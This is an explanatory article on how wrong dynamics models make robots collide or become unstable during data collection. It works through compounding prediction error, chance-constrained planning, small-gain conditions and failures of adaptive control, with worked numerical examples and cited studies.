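# Robot Crashes and Instability During Data Collection: Failures Caused by Inaccurate Dynamics Models

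## Why does a robot collect data with a model it cannot yet trust?

A dynamics model predicts a robot's next state from its current state and the command it receives. Engineers use such models to plan motions and to train controllers in simulation before the robot moves. No dynamics model of a real robot is exact. Engineers usually improve a model by running the robot, recording how it responds, and fitting the model to the recordings, so during those runs the robot moves based on predictions that are partly wrong. Often it only overshoots by a few centimetres, but sometimes it hits something, falls over, or starts to shake harder and harder.

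### States, commands and the model that links them

The *state* of a robot is the set of numbers that describes its situation at one instant, mostly positions and velocities. A cart on a straight track needs only two numbers, its distance from one end and its speed. A humanoid needs many more. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which taught agile movements to the Unitree G1 humanoid, recorded 59 numbers at every time step, covering the position, orientation and velocities of the body and the angle and speed of each of 23 joints.

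A *command* is what the control computer sends to the motors at each step, such as a torque or a target angle. The *controller*, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is the rule that chooses each command based on the state. The robot and controller form a *closed loop* because sensors measure the effect of each command and the controller uses those measurements to choose the next one.

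Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, write the true dynamics as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command and $w_k$ is a random disturbance, a gust of wind for instance. They then split $f$ into two parts, $f = \bar f + \hat f$. The part $\bar f$ is the *nominal model*, the one the robot starts with, usually from physics and the maker's data. The part $\hat f$ is the *residual dynamics*, everything in the true motion that the nominal model leaves out and that the robot has to learn from data. *Model error* is the difference between what the dynamics model predicts and what the robot does. At the start it equals the whole of the residual dynamics, and learning is supposed to shrink it.

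### A cart that brakes too late

Suppose the cart rolls towards the wall at 2 m/s, and its nominal model assumes that full braking slows it at 4 m/s². A body that slows at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2a)$ before it stops, so the model predicts a stopping distance of $2^2/(2 \times 4) = 0.5$ m. The controller starts to brake 0.7 m from the wall, leaving a predicted margin of 0.2 m.

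The real brakes slow the cart at only 2.5 m/s². The cart needs $2^2/(2 \times 2.5) = 0.8$ m to stop but has 0.7 m, so it hits the wall at $\sqrt{2^2 - 2 \times 2.5 \times 0.7} = \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.7 m/s.

A margin of 40 per cent over the predicted distance is too small, because it covers true decelerations only down to about 2.9 m/s² and the cart slows at 2.5 m/s². The sensors show early in the braking that the cart is slowing too little, but the controller cannot correct this because the brakes are already fully on. The speed record from the run, however, gives the true deceleration, and a controller using a model fitted to it would start braking at least 0.8 m out.

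### The data-collection cycle

In control engineering, *system identification* means fitting a dynamics model to recorded motion. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) describes its three usual phases: gathering data, choosing a class of model, and estimating the parameters. A learning robot repeats this sequence. Its software uses the current model to plan a motion or train a controller. The robot then carries out a *rollout*, one run of that plan or controller, while a computer records the states and commands. The software adjusts the model to fit this record and uses the updated model in the next round.

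The humanoid project illustrates one full cycle. Gao and colleagues first trained controllers in a simulator to imitate human movements taken from video. They ran those controllers on the real G1 and recorded its commands and motion. When they replayed the commands in the simulator, the simulated robot drifted from the recorded motion, so they trained a correction that adjusts each command to make the two motions match. For example, if the simulated motors are too strong, the simulated robot can jump where the real one cannot, and the correction learns to weaken the leg commands. They then retrained the controllers in the corrected simulator and ran them on the robot again.

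Other designs update the model more often or do more of the training inside it. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), the controller plans a short distance ahead, acts, measures and updates the model while the vehicle keeps moving, without returning to a starting point between runs. The paper tests this on a drone and a racing car. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains the controller mostly inside the learned model and uses the environment to collect fresh data.

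A robot has to collect data on real hardware because a simulator, though cheap and safe, is itself a nominal model. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of the differences between simulated and real robots, argues that perfect fidelity is impractical because friction, sensor delay and similar effects are too complex to reproduce in full. Its procedure for moving a controller from simulation to hardware therefore ends with testing on the real robot, adjusting the simulator and training again. Parts also wear, and motors and batteries behave differently as they warm up, so a robot that matched its model last month may need new data now.

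### Three sources of model error

A model has **wrong parameters** when its equations are right but a number in them is wrong, as with the cart's 4 m/s². The wrong number is commonly a mass or friction value. Brunke and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a payload with an unknown mass distribution. This kind of error is the easiest to reduce because it shrinks at a predictable rate with more data. For a linear model with random noise, Lu and colleagues give an estimation error that falls with $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded steps, so four times the data halve the error. This holds only if the commands vary enough to excite the different ways the system can respond, so repeating one gentle manoeuvre a thousand times is not enough.

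**Unmodelled dynamics** are real effects that the form of the model cannot represent, whatever its parameter values. Aljalbout and colleagues list many of them. Links that the simulator treats as rigid bend under load, and gears have play. Motors respond late, and their electronics cap the current. A battery's voltage sags when the robot accelerates hard, which reduces the available torque just when the robot needs it most. Surfaces in contact alternate between sticking and slipping, which the simplified contact models in most simulators capture badly.

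Refitting moves an error of this kind somewhere else rather than removing it. Suppose the cart's brakes do deliver 4 m/s², but start to act 0.15 s after the command. At 2 m/s the cart rolls 0.3 m before the brakes act and then needs another 0.5 m to stop. The total is 0.8 m, the same as with the weak brakes, though the cart hits the wall harder, at about 0.9 m/s. An engineer who has only the stopping distance from a test on an open track, and a model with no delay in it, will fit a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², which reproduces the test exactly. But at 1 m/s the refitted model predicts a stop in 0.2 m, and the cart takes 0.275 m.

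Gao and colleagues found a comparable limit when they treated one simulator as reality and tried to match it with another. Without correction, replaying one second of motion gave an average position error of 80.8 mm. Tuning the body's mass, centre of mass and joint controller gains reduced the error only to 77.6 mm, while their learned correction reduced it to 37.9 mm. Most of the mismatch seems to have come from effects that those parameters could not represent.

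A flexible model such as a neural network can represent almost any dynamics, and only recorded motion determines which dynamics it learns. Where it has no data, it extrapolates. In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025), a model of a soft arm trained without any obstacle in the workspace predicts that the arm will pass straight through a rigid ball, while a model trained with the ball present reproduces the way the arm deforms against it.

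The sources overlap in practice, and the humanoid project ran into at least two of them. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded motion clips. The motions overheated the joint motors and two robots broke during data collection, so the team settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints. It chose the ankles partly because the G1's ankle has a mechanical linkage that conventional modelling handles poorly.

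### The circular difficulty

Safe motion needs a good model, and a good model needs data from motion. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2020), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories*, call the first deployments on a real robot "fraught with risk", even for a cautious controller that behaved safely in simulation. They also turn the difficulty into a precise question. Let $S$ be the *safe set*, the states that count as acceptable; for the cart, those short of the wall. Let $U_0$ be the set of all dynamics that are possible before any data arrive, and let $U_k$ be those that still agree with the record after $k$ rollouts. The next rollout may start only from a state in

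$$S_k = \bigcap_{f \in U_k} S(f),$$

where $S(f)$ holds the starting states from which the robot would stay in the safe set if $f$ were the truth. A starting state qualifies, in other words, only if it is safe under every candidate that the data have not yet ruled out.

The cart can learn safely under this rule if someone can guarantee a range for its deceleration. Suppose the deceleration is known to lie between 2 and 4 m/s². In the worst case, the cart needs 1.0 m to stop from 2 m/s, so the first test starts braking 1.0 m out. The cart stops after 0.8 m, so its deceleration must be 2.5 m/s². After this one overcautious run, it can safely start braking 0.8 m out.

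The first test's safety depends on the assumed range being correct. If the true figure were 1.5 m/s², the same test would drive the cart into the wall at 1 m/s. Without a range, no first test can be guaranteed safe, which is why Ahmadi and colleagues state that safe learning is impossible unless one assumes something about the dynamics. Even sensible assumptions may not be enough. For linear systems, their algorithm either recovers the true dynamics or certifies that no safe sequence of one-step experiments can recover them.

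So every method has to start with some knowledge or data that it did not collect itself. Lu and colleagues, who had the cooling of Google's data centres in mind, assume that the operator knows one action that is safe to keep applying. In a data centre, this could be running the fans and cooling water at very high settings, which is expensive but keeps the air cold. Their method starts with actions close to the safe one and gradually widens the range it explores. A parked cart can stay safe by not moving, but a drone in the air has no option that simple, because cutting its motors would make it crash. The method of Eisele and colleagues needs less knowledge of the physics, but it requires a first set of data from the real environment and does not address how to collect that data safely.

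Caution also slows learning, so the robot has to stay cautious for longer. In experiments reported in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), a learner gained information about the dynamics more slowly under strict safety thresholds than under loose ones.

### Safe exploration as an AI safety problem

AI safety research calls this difficulty *safe exploration*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper describes exploration as taking actions that do not look best on present information but help a system learn about its environment. Exploring in a video game can lose points at worst, whereas a robot helicopter that explores can fly into the ground. The paper notes that engineers often use a hard-coded override, such as making the helicopter climb whenever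 it gets too low, and that this works as long as the designers can list every possible catastrophe in advance. Such overrides are an early form of what engineers now call a safety filter.

The term "safe exploration" is older than the paper by Amodei and colleagues. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments for AI safety problems, credits it to work by Pecka and Svoboda from 2014, and Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied problem on their list. Their contribution was to put it on the AI safety agenda, next to problems that have little to do with robots. Their formulation is also looser than the one common in robotics. They ask that exploration not cause harm that outweighs its long-term value, while Ahmadi and colleagues, like most who work on physical machines, require the robot to stay in the safe set throughout.

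The 2016 paper groups accidents by where the process went wrong. In one group, the designer has specified the wrong objective, so even a perfectly informed system would do harm. Safe exploration belongs to another group, in which the objective is correct but poor data or an inadequate model causes the damage. The cart's crash also belongs to this group. If the programmer had rewarded a fast arrival at the wall and forgotten to penalise contact, the objective would have been at fault, and no improvement to the braking model would have prevented the crash.

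Faulty perception is a third possibility. A cart whose range sensor reads 0.9 m when the wall is 0.7 m away can crash even with a perfect dynamics model. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore measure the gap between predicted and real motion separately from the gap between simulated and real sensor readings. Crashes from either cause may look the same to an observer. To test for errors in the dynamics, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending the same sequence of commands to the simulator and the hardware and comparing the responses. Because the commands are fixed in advance, a misreading sensor cannot alter them. If an independent instrument tracks the motion, any remaining difference points to the dynamics model.

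## How does a small model error become a collision?

The cart hit the wall because of one wrong prediction about one manoeuvre. Most robots plan over many short steps. Their software predicts the state one step ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next, so an error in the first becomes part of the input to the second. A model that is 1 cm off after one step can be more than half a metre off after twenty, and the robot may then hit a pillar that its planned path cleared by 30 cm.

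### How errors build up

Let $E_k$ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after $k$ steps. It starts at $E_0 = 0$, because the plan starts from the state the robot is actually in. At each step the model adds a fresh error of at most $e$. The gap that already exists changes too, because the same command can carry two nearby states closer together or further apart. If one step can multiply their distance by at most $L$, then

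$$E_{k+1} \le L\,E_k + e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

The last expression needs $L \neq 1$. For $L = 1$ the sum is simply $eH$. With $e$ = 1 cm, the limits are:

| Growth factor $L$ | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm | below 5 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 20 cm | no limit |
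| 1.1 | 16 cm | 57 cm | no limit |

Over a long plan, the growth factor $L$ matters more than the single-step error $e$. Doubling $e$ doubles every entry, while raising $L$ from 1.1 to 1.2 more than triples the 20-step figure, from 57 cm to 187 cm.

Without feedback, the system's physics determines $L$. Friction brings a hanging pendulum to rest from wherever it starts, so nearby states converge. A broom balanced on a palm tips faster the further it leans, so nearby states diverge. Feedback can change $L$. The row for 0.8 describes a robot whose controller measures the robot's distance from the plan and removes a fifth of it at every step. This keeps the distance below $e/(1-L)$, which is 5 cm, however long the run lasts.

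*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a version of this bound for models that predict probabilities. It calls the effect the "compounding error phenomenon" and cites work by Lorenz from 1972 as an early observation of it. Newer proofs differ in what they assume. In *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models, $L$ belongs to the learned model and $e$ is its largest error on states that the real system passes through. Engineers can estimate both from recorded motion. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), $L$ belongs to the true dynamics, and $e$ must also cover the states that the prediction passes through, which may include states no robot has ever visited. Both versions give a worst case. The actual gap is usually smaller because real errors point in different directions and partly cancel.

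A model can avoid chaining one-step predictions by predicting the state twenty steps ahead directly from the whole list of commands. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) takes this approach but finds that the twenty-step relation can be harder to learn than the one-step relation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews this and other remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem, and that motion with a lot of contact is especially hard. A foot that just clears a kerb and a foot that just catches it start from almost the same state and end up in very different ones, so no moderate value of $L$ covers both.

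### Error growth in learned models

In *FalconWing*, Miao, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured how prediction error grows on a real aircraft, a 150 g foam aeroplane that flies indoors. They fitted a dynamics model to landings flown by a human pilot and compared its predictions with the recorded flights. Averaged over ten trajectories, the predicted position was off by 0.28 cm after one step and 15.9 cm after 20 steps (one second of flight). The error grew by a factor of 57, which is the factor the formula gives for $L = 1.1$.

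The match does not prove that the error grew exponentially. A constant error in velocity would multiply the one-step figure by 20, and a constant error in acceleration would multiply it by about 400, so some mixture of the two could also give 57. The arena had no motion-capture system, so Miao and colleagues estimated the true positions from the onboard camera, and part of the gap may come from those estimates. They call the 16 cm drift negligible in a 40 m arena, though it would matter a great deal in a doorway. A controller trained on the model landed the aircraft on a 2 m wide pad in eight of ten attempts.

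The training method also affects whether a model's errors grow. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined neural-network models of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, using only simulated data. Singh started two copies of a model from almost identical internal states, gave them the same commands and tracked the gap between them. The gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second in models trained to predict only one step ahead, but shrank at 0.43 per second in models trained on their own predictions over eight steps. At the robot's 50 steps per second, those rates correspond to $L$ values of about 1.012 and 0.991.

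The one-step models had 14 per cent less error than the eight-step models over a single step, but 2.6 times as much after two seconds. Choosing a model by its one-step accuracy would therefore have meant picking the worse one for planning. Even the eight-step models misplaced the robot by 0.51 m over two seconds in which it walked 1.5 m. That is a larger error than the 0.45 m that came from simply assuming the robot kept its last measured velocity.

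A model can have a low growth rate and still be inaccurate. For example, a model that always predicts the same standing pose would erase any difference between two starting states, but it would be useless. Singh found 17 models that were worse after two seconds than a forecast of no change, and 15 of them had a growth rate at or below zero. Conversely, the model released by ANYmal's original research team amplified small deviations at 0.70 per second but still had low errors, which the formula allows if $e$ is small enough and the plan is short.

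### From a wrong prediction to a wrong decision

A prediction error does no damage until the robot acts on it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how learned models lead to unsafe behaviour, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that planning software tends to increase the risk, because an optimiser can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

Suppose a planner compares a hundred routes past a pillar and picks the shortest one that the model predicts to be clear. The model's errors shift some predicted routes away from the pillar and others towards it. If an error makes a safe route appear to hit the pillar, the planner discards it, and the robot loses a little time. If an error makes a colliding route look clear, that route is probably among the shortest, since it cuts closest to the pillar, so the planner is likely to choose it. Although the errors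 may average zero over all hundred routes, this selection biases the errors on the chosen routes towards hiding collisions.

Routes that minimise distance or another objective also tend to run along the edge of the safe set. A robot that passes 2 m from an obstacle can be 16 cm off course without hitting it, but on an optimised path with no added margin, any error towards the obstacle can cause a collision.

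This is one reason why better predictions do not always lead to safer motion. Singh trained 18 copies of the released ANYmal model further on new data, and all 18 predicted more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Singh then trained walking controllers in these models and tested them in a separate physics simulator. The original model had produced controllers that walked, but 13 of the copies produced controllers that failed. Optimistic predictions about particular actions may not be the cause in every case, but the result is consistent with the survey's point that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

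### How much clearance feedback requires

Robots rarely carry out a long plan without feedback. In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several learned models of a 1.3 kg quadrotor, with and without feedback. In offline tests, a conventional neural network running on its own predictions had an average position error of 8.80 m. After 60 steps, or three seconds, its error was about 2.4 times as large as when it received the true state at each step. In outdoor flight with a controller that used the same kind of network, the quadrotor strayed from the planned path by an average of 0.39 to 0.61 m, depending on the manoeuvre. The controller planned at most a second ahead and started each new plan from the measured state, so errors had little time to build up. The offline and outdoor tests used different trajectories, so comparing their errors gives only a rough measure of how much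 feedback helps. The best model in the study had an offline error of 1.43 m and a flight error of 0.24 to 0.45 m.

Feedback leaves an error of its own, and Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, prove how large it can get. Their controller uses a learned estimate of the residual dynamics, here an unknown force such as wind, and cancels the force it expects. It also pushes the robot back towards the plan. Let $\epsilon$ be the part of the force that the estimate gets wrong and $\epsilon_m$ its largest possible size. Let $\tilde q$ be the distance from the planned position, and combine the errors in velocity and position into one quantity, $s = \dot{\tilde q} + \Lambda \tilde q$. With $M$ for the robot's mass or inertia, $C$ for forces that arise from its own rotation, and $K$ for the strength of the correction, the closed loop obeys

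$$M\dot s + (C + K)\,s = \epsilon .$$

The proof follows the energy-like quantity $V = s^\top M s$, which changes at a rate of at most $-2\lambda_{\min}(K)\|s\|^2 + 2\|s\|\,\epsilon_m$, where $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is the weakest correction in any direction. The first term is the controller pulling inwards, and it grows with the square of the deviation. The second is the model error pushing outwards, and it grows only in proportion. Once $\|s\|$ exceeds $\epsilon_m/\lambda_{\min}(K)$, the inward pull wins. The robot's total deviation in position and velocity therefore shrinks exponentially towards a ball of radius

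$$\gamma\,\epsilon_m ,$$

where the gain $\gamma$ depends only on $M$, $K$ and $\Lambda$.

For a 1 kg robot moving along a line, with $K$ = 5 kg/s and $\Lambda$ = 2 per second, the position part of the bound is $\epsilon_m/(K\Lambda)$, or 10 cm for every newton of model error. The controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 10 N/m, so a steady 2 N wind that the model omits pushes the robot 20 cm to the side of its plan and holds it there. The robot hits an obstacle 15 cm from the planned path but misses one at 25 cm. Under the theorem, a plan counts as safe only if its clearance exceeds the radius everywhere. A wider gap, a better model or a stiffer controller can satisfy this condition, though a stiffer controller brings its own risks.

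Liu and colleagues build the rule into data collection. Their software draws a tube of the right radius around each candidate motion and rejects any motion whose tube leaves the safe set. The robot performs the most demanding motion that remains, and the software retrains the model on the new data. They tested this in simulation on a drone that had to land quickly and on a pendulum in an unknown wind. The pendulum had to swing one radian to either side without passing 1.5 radians. The software started with small swings and allowed larger ones as the error estimate shrank and the tubes narrowed.

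A real robot can violate the theorem's conditions. The motors must deliver whatever force the controller commands. A robot that starts well away from its plan begins outside the ball and needs time to enter it. The largest error $\epsilon_m$ must also cover every state the robot might drift into, and nobody knows its value before the data are collected. The software estimates it from the model's predicted uncertainty, so if that uncertainty is too low, the tube is too thin.

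### Planning with a stated risk

Guarding against the largest possible error can rule out every useful path. Many planners accept a small stated risk instead, in the form of a *chance constraint*. Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, treat the future state $x(t)$ as random and require

$$\Pr\big(x(t) \in \mathcal F\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad\text{at every time } t,$$

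where $\mathcal F$ is the safe set and $\varepsilon$ the accepted risk. For a flat wall, they turn this into a required distance. The average predicted path must stay at least $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations from the wall. At a risk of 5 per cent, that is 4.4 standard deviations, so if the model expects a spread of 10 cm, the path keeps 44 cm away.

The margin of 4.4 standard deviations is generous because it covers a spread of any shape with the same mean and variance. A bell-shaped spread would need only 1.6 standard deviations for the same risk. If the spread is bell-shaped and the model estimates its size correctly, a path planned 4.4 standard deviations from the wall should cross it less than once in 100,000 times.

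A chance constraint of 5 per cent limits the risk at each instant, so the risk over a whole run can be higher. The calculation also relies on the model for both the average path and the spread around it. If the predicted average path is 30 cm off, the calculated risk is still 5 per cent, even though the true risk may be higher.

### Collisions of a simulated spacecraft robot

Nakka and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated 17 kg robot that moves in two dimensions like a spacecraft, using eight thrusters of limited strength. The nominal model leaves out friction, which slows the robot by about 2 per cent every second. A robot that sets off at 0.25 m/s and coasts for 40 seconds, the length of the planned runs, would travel only 6.9 m, while the frictionless model predicts 10 m.

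The robot first gathered 40 data points in a small safe area around its starting position. The planner needed that many to find any acceptable path, because with less data the predicted spread can be too wide to fit between the obstacles. Nakka and colleagues then ran 15 epochs, each a full round of the data-collection cycle with the robot under feedback control. The course had a wall on one side and a round obstacle with a radius of 2.5 m.

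They compared three kinds of plan. A nominal plan used the frictionless model and ignored uncertainty. A performance plan used the learned model and minimised thruster effort while allowing a 5 per cent risk. An information-seeking plan allowed the same risk but passed through states where the learned model was least certain, because data from those states improve the model most. They counted collisions in 1,000 simulated rollouts of each kind of plan per epoch, with no safety filter to override dangerous commands.

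| Plan | Accepted risk | Collisions per 1,000 rollouts, epoch 1 | Collisions per 1,000 rollouts, epoch 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | none stated | 699 | 563 |
| Information-seeking | 5% | 227 | 107 |
| Performance | 5% | 51 | 38 |

Planning with a learned model and a stated risk greatly reduced collisions. In the first epoch, with only 40 data points to learn from, the performance plans had fewer than a tenth as many collisions as the nominal plans. Their collision rate was also close to the stated risk of 5 per cent, given that chance alone would shift a count of 50 by about seven in either direction. The information-seeking plans collided at more than four times the stated rate in the first epoch and at twice that rate in the last, although the variance of the model's friction predictions had fallen by 70 per cent by then. Because the margin was generous, even 51 collisions are more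 than a correct, bell-shaped spread would produce.

Nakka and colleagues give two reasons for the excess. The first is that learning error shifts the constraint. The planner's risk guarantee applies to the path it predicts, but the real robot follows that path only to within a tracking error, much as in the theorem of Liu and colleagues. When Nakka and colleagues include this error in the calculation, the guarantee still holds, but for a displaced wall. If the displacement is 20 cm, the robot has a 95 per cent chance of staying on the safe side of a line 20 cm behind the real wall's surface, so it can hit the wall without crossing that line. The displacement depends on the error in the friction estimate and vanishes only as the learned model converges to the true dynamics.

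The second reason is that the thrusters reach their limits. Where the model is very uncertain, the planned motion can require more thrust than the robot has. The robot then drifts off its path and cannot correct itself, like the cart with its brakes fully on. The proof behind the risk guarantee assumes that the controller always pulls the robot back towards its plan, which is not true when the thrusters are at their limits.

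Both reasons apply most strongly to the information-seeking plans, which take the robot to the states where the model is least certain. The robot needs many of these runs to learn. If it makes one per epoch without a filter, and its collision rate stays between the first and last figures in the table, it has a 2 to 18 per cent chance of completing all 15 runs without a collision. For the performance plans, the chance is only about one in two, even though the risk of each run is close to the stated level.

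These counts all come from simulation on one course, where the robot had to learn only drag proportional to its speed. The learned model did not have to account for contact, delay or flexing parts. On hardware with those effects, the displacement of the wall would probably be larger and shrink more slowly, though the experiment does not show by how much.

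## When does a wrong model make a robot unstable?

Stiff feedback reduces the clearance a robot needs around obstacles, but the designer uses a model to choose how strongly the controller corrects deviations. If the robot responds more strongly or later than the model predicts, the corrections can drive it away from the plan. The result is *instability*, in which small deviations grow instead of dying away. An unstable robot can damage itself even with no obstacle nearby. On a humanoid, instability can look like thrashing limbs.

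### Stable on the model, unstable on the robot

Take a robot that balances on two wheels, and let $x_k$ be its lean in degrees at step $k$. Without help from the motors, the lean grows by a fifth at every step. With them, it follows

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + b\,u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the command and $b$ is the strength with which a command acts on the lean. The nominal model has $b = 1$. On that model the rule $u_k = -1.2\,x_k$ looks ideal, because it predicts a lean of zero after a single step. The real robot, under the same rule, obeys

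$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,(1-b)\,x_k .$$

The lean dies away only if the multiplier $1.2(1-b)$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires a true $b$ between about 0.17 and 1.83.

| True $b$ | Multiplier per step | Size of a 1° lean after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 2.2° |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0° |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.006° |
| 2.0 | −1.2 | 6.2° |

At $b = 2$, every correction is in the right direction but twice as large as it should be. The lean goes from 1° to −1.2°, then to 1.44° and −1.73°. After 20 steps the formula gives a lean of more than 38°, though a real robot would have fallen by then. At $b = 0.1$, the corrections are too weak, and the robot tips over slowly without oscillating.

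The problem can't be seen while the robot stands exactly upright. At a lean of 0.01° and $b = 2$, the model is off by 0.012°, which may be too small for the sensors to detect. Stability depends on the size of the error relative to the deviation, so even a very small error can make the loop unstable.

Timing errors have a similar effect. Suppose $b$ is exactly 1, but each command acts one step late. The true loop is then $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k - 1.2\,x_{k-1}$, and the robot swings back and forth with an amplitude that grows by almost 10 per cent per step. A gentler rule, $u_k = -0.7\,x_k$, stays stable with the same delay. Without the delay, it is stable for any $b$ from 0.29 to 3.1. However, it recovers more slowly, halving the lean at each step on the nominal model instead of removing it at once. If the factor were below 0.2 instead of 0.7, the controller would correct too little and the robot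 would fall even if the model were perfect.

### The small-gain condition

Control engineers have a general version of this calculation. They split the true closed loop into the loop that the designer expects and the model error, and treat the error as a disturbance that the robot's own commands produce. For the balancing robot, the disturbance is $w_k = (b-1)\,u_k$. The *gain* of each part is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal, with the size of a signal measured over the whole run. If each part is stable by itself and

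$$(\text{gain of the expected loop from } w \text{ to } u) \times (\text{gain of the model error from } u \text{ to } w) < 1,$$

then a disturbance shrinks each time it travels round the loop, and the whole is stable. This is the *small-gain condition*. Under the original rule, a disturbance of 1° produces a command of 1.2, so the condition reads $1.2\,|b-1| < 1$, which gives the same limits of 0.17 and 1.83.

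The condition guarantees stability, but a loop that fails it may still be stable. For the gentler rule, the gain from $w$ to $u$ is $0.7/(1-0.5) = 1.4$, so the condition allows $b$ only up to 1.71, though the true limit is 3.1. The condition is this strict because it covers every error of a given size, whatever its sign or timing. To use it, the designer needs only a bound on the size of the error, which is often all that a data set can provide.

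For a robot with many states, suppose an engineer estimates a linear model $x_{k+1} = \hat A x_k + \hat B u_k$ from recorded motion and designs a controller $u_k = K x_k$. If the estimates of $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are wrong by at most $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$, the true loop is stable whenever

$$g\,\big(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B \|K\|\big) < 1,$$

where $g$ is the gain of the expected loop from a disturbance to the state. A large $K$ multiplies any error in $\hat B$, so an aggressive controller requires a more accurate model. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, build a refined form of this condition into the design itself. They fit the model, bound its error, and then look for the controller with the lowest guaranteed cost over every system within the bound, an approach known as robust control. With too little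 data the bound may be so wide that no controller qualifies, and the robot needs more recordings first.

### Controllers that change while the robot runs

Unlike the controllers discussed so far, which keep the same rule throughout a run, an *adaptive controller* adjusts its own settings as it goes, which could help when the model is wrong. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved several such schemes stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the order of the robot's dynamics, roughly the number of separate lags between command and response. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) examined what happens without that assumption.

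Their main example is a simulated system with output $y$ and a nominal model with a single lag, $\dot y = -y + 2u$. The true system also has a faster pair of lags that the model omits, such as a flexible link or a slow actuator might add. The controller feeds back $-\kappa y$. On the nominal model, the deviation then decays at a rate of $1 + 2\kappa$, so stronger feedback always speeds up the decay. With a fixed $\kappa$, the true system becomes unstable at about $\kappa = 17$. The simulations started with $\kappa$ at 0.65, which seems to leave a wide margin.

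The adaptation rule calculates the error between the measured output and the output of a reference model, which describes the response the designer wants. It changes each controller setting at a rate proportional to this error times the signal that the setting multiplies. If the error and the signal contain an oscillation of the same frequency and phase, their product has a positive average, and the setting keeps moving for as long as the oscillation lasts. A small persistent error can therefore build up an arbitrarily strong correction. Rohrs and colleagues prove that the gain of this part of the loop is infinite.

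The small-gain condition cannot be used when the gain is infinite. The older stability proofs relied instead on the timing of the response. If the response never lags the command by more than a quarter of a cycle, corrections oppose the error no matter how strong they become. The single-lag model meets this requirement, but the true system's lag reaches half a cycle at 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 oscillations per second. At that frequency, a correction meant to oppose the motion arrives so late that it reinforces it.

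A command that oscillates at this frequency, where the lag is 180°, can destabilise the loop directly. In the simulation, the output and the controller settings grew steadily and then the motion became violently unstable, although the settings were still well inside the stable region according to a linearised analysis. The system remained stable under a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second, where the lag is 133°.

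A persistent disturbance in the measured output can make the loop unstable without being at a special frequency. In one run, the command was constant and the disturbance oscillated at 5 radians per second. The output appeared to settle, but the feedback setting kept drifting until the loop went unstable. A constant offset in the measurement had the same effect, even with a command of zero. The robot's motion would have shown little change for most of either run.

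Rohrs and colleagues list these disturbances at 3 to 8 millionths, against a command of 0.3. Those sizes are hard to reconcile with the adaptation rule. The drift rate is about half the product of the two oscillation amplitudes, so at 8 millionths the feedback setting would take centuries to rise by one. The rule produces drift for a disturbance of any size, but the drift rate is proportional to the square of that size. A real machine would therefore probably fail in this way less easily than the printed figures imply.

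They concluded that none of the algorithms they considered could be "used with confidence in a practical control system design". Low-pass filters on the measurements, which other researchers had suggested, did not fix the problem. *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, 1982), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, reaches the same result for controllers that update in discrete steps, as digital ones do. All of this evidence comes from analysis and simulation of algorithms that had few of the protections engineers added later.

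### Quiet data and sudden bursts

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews this counterexample along with several other unexpected instabilities, and considers some practitioners' distrust of adaptive control warranted. One of these instabilities is *bursting*, in which a control loop that has been calm for a long time suddenly oscillates, then becomes calm again. Bursting can happen even when the form of the model is correct.

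The balancing robot shows why. Let both numbers in its model be unknown, so that the software has to estimate $a$ and $b$ in $x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + b\,u_k$, and let it run under the gentle rule $u_k = -0.7\,x_k$. The true values are 1.2 and 1, and the recordings show the lean halving at every step. But every pair of values with

$$a - 0.7\,b = 0.5$$

predicts exactly that. The pair $a = 0.71$, $b = 0.3$ fits the record as well as the truth does. As long as the command is always the same multiple of the lean, more data of the same kind cannot separate the two.

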